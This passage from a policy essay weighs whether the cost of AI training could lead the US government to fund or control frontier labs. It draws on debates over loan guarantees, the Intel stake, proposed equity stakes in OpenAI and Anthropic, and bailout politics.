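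Most of Lehane's letter was about electricity and equipment. He wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, about twice what it added in 2024. China added 429 gigawatts that year. He also asked for faster permits, federal loans for power lines, and grants, loans or guarantees for manufacturers of scarce parts, some of which take more than two years to arrive. The government could provide some of this money under existing law, through the Energy Department's loan office and the Defense Production Act. These requests fit Aschenbrenner's view that power and construction limit the largest clusters more than money does.

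Nine days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further, suggesting that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as Wingrove reported in *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025), she thought federal involvement would make chips and data centres cheaper to finance and let companies like OpenAI take on more debt. This is a mild form of the cost argument, because Friar claimed only that private lenders would lend more with the state behind the loans, not that they had refused to lend.

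The White House rejected the idea the next day. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. Officials told Wingrove anonymously that they had no plans to consider a backstop. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, and Friar withdrew her remark.

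Altman said that OpenAI had discussed federal guarantees for chip factories but had not formally applied for any. He treated these as a separate matter, part of rebuilding the American chip supply. But PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that in September 2025 OpenAI also recommended guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips at scale. Chips made up about three-quarters of the cost of a site in Anthropic's deals. A guarantee for chip purchases would therefore cover most of a site's cost, even if it were not called a data-centre guarantee.

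In a letter to Sacks published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the administration had prepared any explicit or implicit backstop. In January, Senator Warren's office (2026) listed OpenAI's appeals for tax credits, loans and other federal support since March 2025. The list is fair evidence that OpenAI wanted public money but weaker evidence that it needed it, since any borrower would like a cheaper loan.

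OpenAI's finances looked stretched at the time. It had committed $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. Yet it leased a 10-gigawatt campus the following August, after the White House had refused a federal guarantee, which suggests that its plans did not depend on one. Nvidia is now reportedly negotiating to guarantee $250 billion for the campus, so a supplier may take the role that Friar had suggested for the government. If those talks failed and no other guarantor came forward, the argument that costs will force a government project would look considerably stronger.

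Altman also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. PC Gamer quotes him in favour of a "strategic national reserve of computing power" that would serve the government rather than private companies. According to CIOL's (2025) account of his post, governments might also buy a lot of computing power and decide how to use it. This is the closest of OpenAI's proposals to a government AGI project, because the state would both pay for the machines and choose what ran on them. However, a reserve used for ordinary government work, such as weather forecasts and tax records, wouldn't be an AGI project, and Altman didn't justify the reserve by saying that companies were running out of money.

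### The Intel stake

The government has been more willing to put money into chip production. In August 2025 it bought 9.9% of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, at $20.47 a share. According to Tom's Hardware, it paid by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories. The government had already set this money aside, but taxpayers now got shares in return.

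Trump came to regard the stake mainly as a good investment. In May 2026 he said he regretted asking for only 10% (Shontell, 2026, *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump*). By the end of September he put the gain at about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government also gets 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earn from some chip sales to China, in exchange for export licences.

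The government's stake in Intel offers limited support for the cost argument. It shows that this administration is willing to own part of a technology company, and that a company short of money may have to accept the government as a shareholder. But the government's money was for chip factories, and buyers of AI chips had no trouble paying for the chips. More American factories would help future clusters by easing the chip shortage, but they wouldn't help a lab that could no longer borrow.

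The federal government can also help by providing land, as with the $100 billion campus planned for an Energy Department site in Kentucky. A developer spends less time finding a site this way but still has to raise the money.

### Shares in the labs

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in the labs as well. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Altman first proposed the idea to him in early 2025. The discussions centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to American households as a dividend. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible partners, according to Lichtenberg. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’* quotes him as saying that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

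Both sides had reason to want AI to be more popular. A Quinnipiac poll cited by NOTUS found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Local opposition was also holding up data centres. Trump also liked the potential profit. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be $60 billion.

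The talks had produced no deal by October. Trump had promised a meeting with the companies, but a week later White House officials wouldn't comment on plans for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. That would be worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation cited by The Decoder, which adds that the plan might need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted other labs to give a similar share. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In late September Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the labs. Asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

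The 5% stake OpenAI offered the government would be worth slightly more than a one-gigawatt data centre, but giving it away would raise no cash to build one. It would also leave OpenAI's owners with less to sell to other investors, though the company might gain goodwill. The offer became public days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the stake would give the government a financial interest to weigh when deciding whether to limit a release.

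OpenAI had proposed a broader version in April, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt the technology. OpenAI suggested that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to pay for it. Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", which would tax the AI industry to fund payments to Americans, according to a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express. Either scheme would redistribute AI profits after the companies had made them.

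A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put 50% of the voting stock of large AI companies into a public fund through a one-time tax payable in shares. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Sanders he couldn't support 50% but would work with him on the general idea.

Paying that dividend to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or just under 5% of the fund. Labs that are still growing usually reinvest their money. If they had to pay the dividend out of their own cash, they would have less to spend on clusters. The $340 billion is also more than the $300 billion that Alphabet may invest in 2027. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then own less of the companies each year.

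Half the votes and board seats would give the government enough control for the labs' work to count as a government AGI project. It would have gained that control because the companies had become so valuable, not because they had run out of money. But the tax could itself leave the labs short of money. Investors who feared a second tax would pay less for new shares, and a lab that could no longer raise money might turn to the government, by then its half-owner. State ownership would then have caused the funding shortage, the reverse of the order in the cost argument.

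Reuters describes one arrangement in which labs would fund clusters by selling shares to the government. The labs need large amounts of capital, and the Intel deal could serve as a model. If a lab accepted such an offer because private investors had refused to buy, that would be the first clear evidence that training costs could force a government project. So far the companies have talked about giving shares to the government while selling others to private buyers for tens of billions of dollars.

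### For and against public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes small government stakes as well as full nationalisation. He sees competition as a way to discover which designs and businesses work, since nobody knows in advance. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and its mistakes would be harder to correct than those of one company among many. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

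This objection is stronger against Sanders's bill than against OpenAI's 5%. Officials with a few non-voting shares in every lab wouldn't have to choose a technical approach, but they might still treat the labs differently from other companies. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government that was both shareholder and regulator might hesitate to enforce safety rules that lowered the value of its shares. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, made a similar criticism in the Reuters report. Even a small stake could create this conflict if it were worth tens of billions of dollars.

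Sacks worried more about political power. He said he could "almost" support the Sanders proposal as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public, but warned that nationalisation would speed up a merging of companies and government that was already under way (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). He feared that officials who owned AI would use it to monitor Americans and decide what they could read.

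Supporters of public ownership think the present owners already have too much of that power. Sanders wants the public to share in the gains from AI and be able to stop harmful uses of it, and he doesn't want a handful of technology executives to decide how human life changes. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also wants half the companies' shares for the public and dismissed smaller offers as "tip money". Other supporters compare AI to Alaska's oil, whose revenue goes into a state fund that pays residents every year. They argue that AI depends heavily on data the public created, so the public should be paid for it.

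The two sides disagree about who should control the labs and their profits, but both expect the labs to be very valuable. Someone who thought the labs soon couldn't afford to train their next model would have little reason to want a half stake in them. So the popularity of public ownership in 2026 is weak evidence about whether training will cost too much for companies.

### Pressure on Anthropic

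The government spent almost nothing on its harshest actions against an AI lab. Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April Trump told CNBC (2026) that a deal for the Pentagon to use Anthropic's models was possible.

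A second dispute followed in June over foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all users after an order from Trump, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). The Commerce Department had also imposed export controls. Axios (2026) observed that American officials usually reserve such treatment for foreign adversaries. Relations had improved by the time Trump spoke to Axios that month, and in September he had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

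Officials acted while Anthropic had plenty of money, as the security view predicts. The company had recently raised $65 billion, and in November it sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public. But Aschenbrenner expected a government project to take over labs' training runs, merge competing labs and pay for their clusters, and officials did none of this with Anthropic. The episode supports his claim that officials won't leave powerful AI entirely to companies, but it is only weak evidence that they will build AGI themselves.

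Orders like these can also reduce how much a lab can spend. Anthropic couldn't charge customers for a model it had switched off. The interruption did no lasting damage, since its revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, but a longer ban could have made its lenders worry about the rent it owes on its chips.

The White House took a more cooperative approach on 29 September 2026, when leading AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord gives officials some influence over how the companies manage risk, but it doesn't make the government a funder or let it direct training.

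### A bailout after a crash

The argument over a bailout continued after Sacks promised there would be none, partly because he wrote later in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Some readers took this as support for a rescue. The next day he denied supporting one and said he didn't think the industry needed it, Asianet Newsable reports.

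AI investment had become even more important to the economy by early 2026. Spending on computers, software and research accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the first quarter's 2% growth, according to Fortune (2026). That figure overstates how much growth an AI crash would remove, because these categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. The United States also imports much of the equipment, so other countries would bear part of the loss. But a sharp fall in AI investment would still hurt the US economy, and officials might well want to prevent it.

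In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025), Semafor editor Reed Albergotti doubts that any AI company is too important to fail. A failed bank can bring down other banks, he argues, but a failed technology company mostly releases talented people to work elsewhere. He recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, almost all of the company's staff said they would leave for Microsoft.

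This described the labs better before they signed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases. If Anthropic failed now, its engineers could find other jobs, but Broadcom could lose as much as $115 billion, and insurers that bought the chip debt would depend on Broadcom's guarantee. Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to step in. Labs can become entangled in this way without anyone planning it, because each guarantee makes a lab's failure more expensive for its suppliers.

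During 2026, opponents of a bailout tried to rule one out in advance. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI crash, but only if they refused to save the industry. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's paper for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for help. The People United, a political action committee, ran a campaign called *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* that asked voters to get pledges from their representatives. On the right, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) warned that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington. This opposition makes the cost argument's fifth premise, that the state will choose to pay, look doubtful in ordinary times,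 though politicians sometimes abandon such pledges in a crisis.

A bailout would not necessarily support the rest of the argument, either. If customers cut their spending on AI, the labs stopped paying rent and the government rescued their lenders, public money would pay for existing clusters that too few people wanted to use. The labs would have failed because demand was weak, not because the next model cost too much. Used chips would also be cheap after a crash, so a government that wanted to build AGI could buy a cluster for much less than companies had paid, and would be entering the field because the price had fallen.

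The case would be different if customers still wanted more computing and the labs' revenue was growing, but lenders and guarantors had reached their limits. A federal rescue would then fill a real gap between the price of a cluster and what private investors could pay. Weak demand and a shortage of financing might appear together, since lenders often pull back when they expect demand to weaken.

### How a guarantee could become a government project

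Defenders of the cost argument can reply that a state project could begin with a financial guarantee rather than a decision to build AGI. Shakeel Hashim, a technology journalist whom Albergotti quotes, thinks public money or a bailout is the "natural endpoint" if politicians really believe the country's survival depends on beating China to AI.

A guarantor can end up controlling a cluster. If a government had Broadcom's right to take over Anthropic's lease after a default, officials would have to decide whether to sell the machines, rent them to another lab or keep them for a national programme. They might keep the machines if they feared that China was catching up.

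Officials could also ask for more in advance. Axios notes that the Trump administration has often taken shares in return for federal money that was meant to come without such conditions. A lab that needed a guarantee for a $300 billion cluster would struggle to refuse the government a board seat or military priority for its chips. The guarantee would look cheap in the federal budget, so Congress might approve it without ever voting for an AGI project.

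Each part of this scenario has a precedent, but no single case has yet combined all three. Intel gave the government shares in return for public money, Broadcom has a claim on a lab's chips, and the Pentagon threatened to compel a lab to work on its terms. The one proposal for a federal guarantee of data-centre financing lasted about a day. A government that acquired a cluster by accident might prefer to sell it quickly, especially if voters were angry about the bailout.

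Sacks's reason for refusing in 2025 may not hold in a larger crisis. He expected other labs to replace any that failed, and they probably could if only one badly run company failed. This would be much harder if Broadcom and Nvidia had both reached the limit of what they could guarantee, because the surviving labs depend on the same suppliers for their next clusters.
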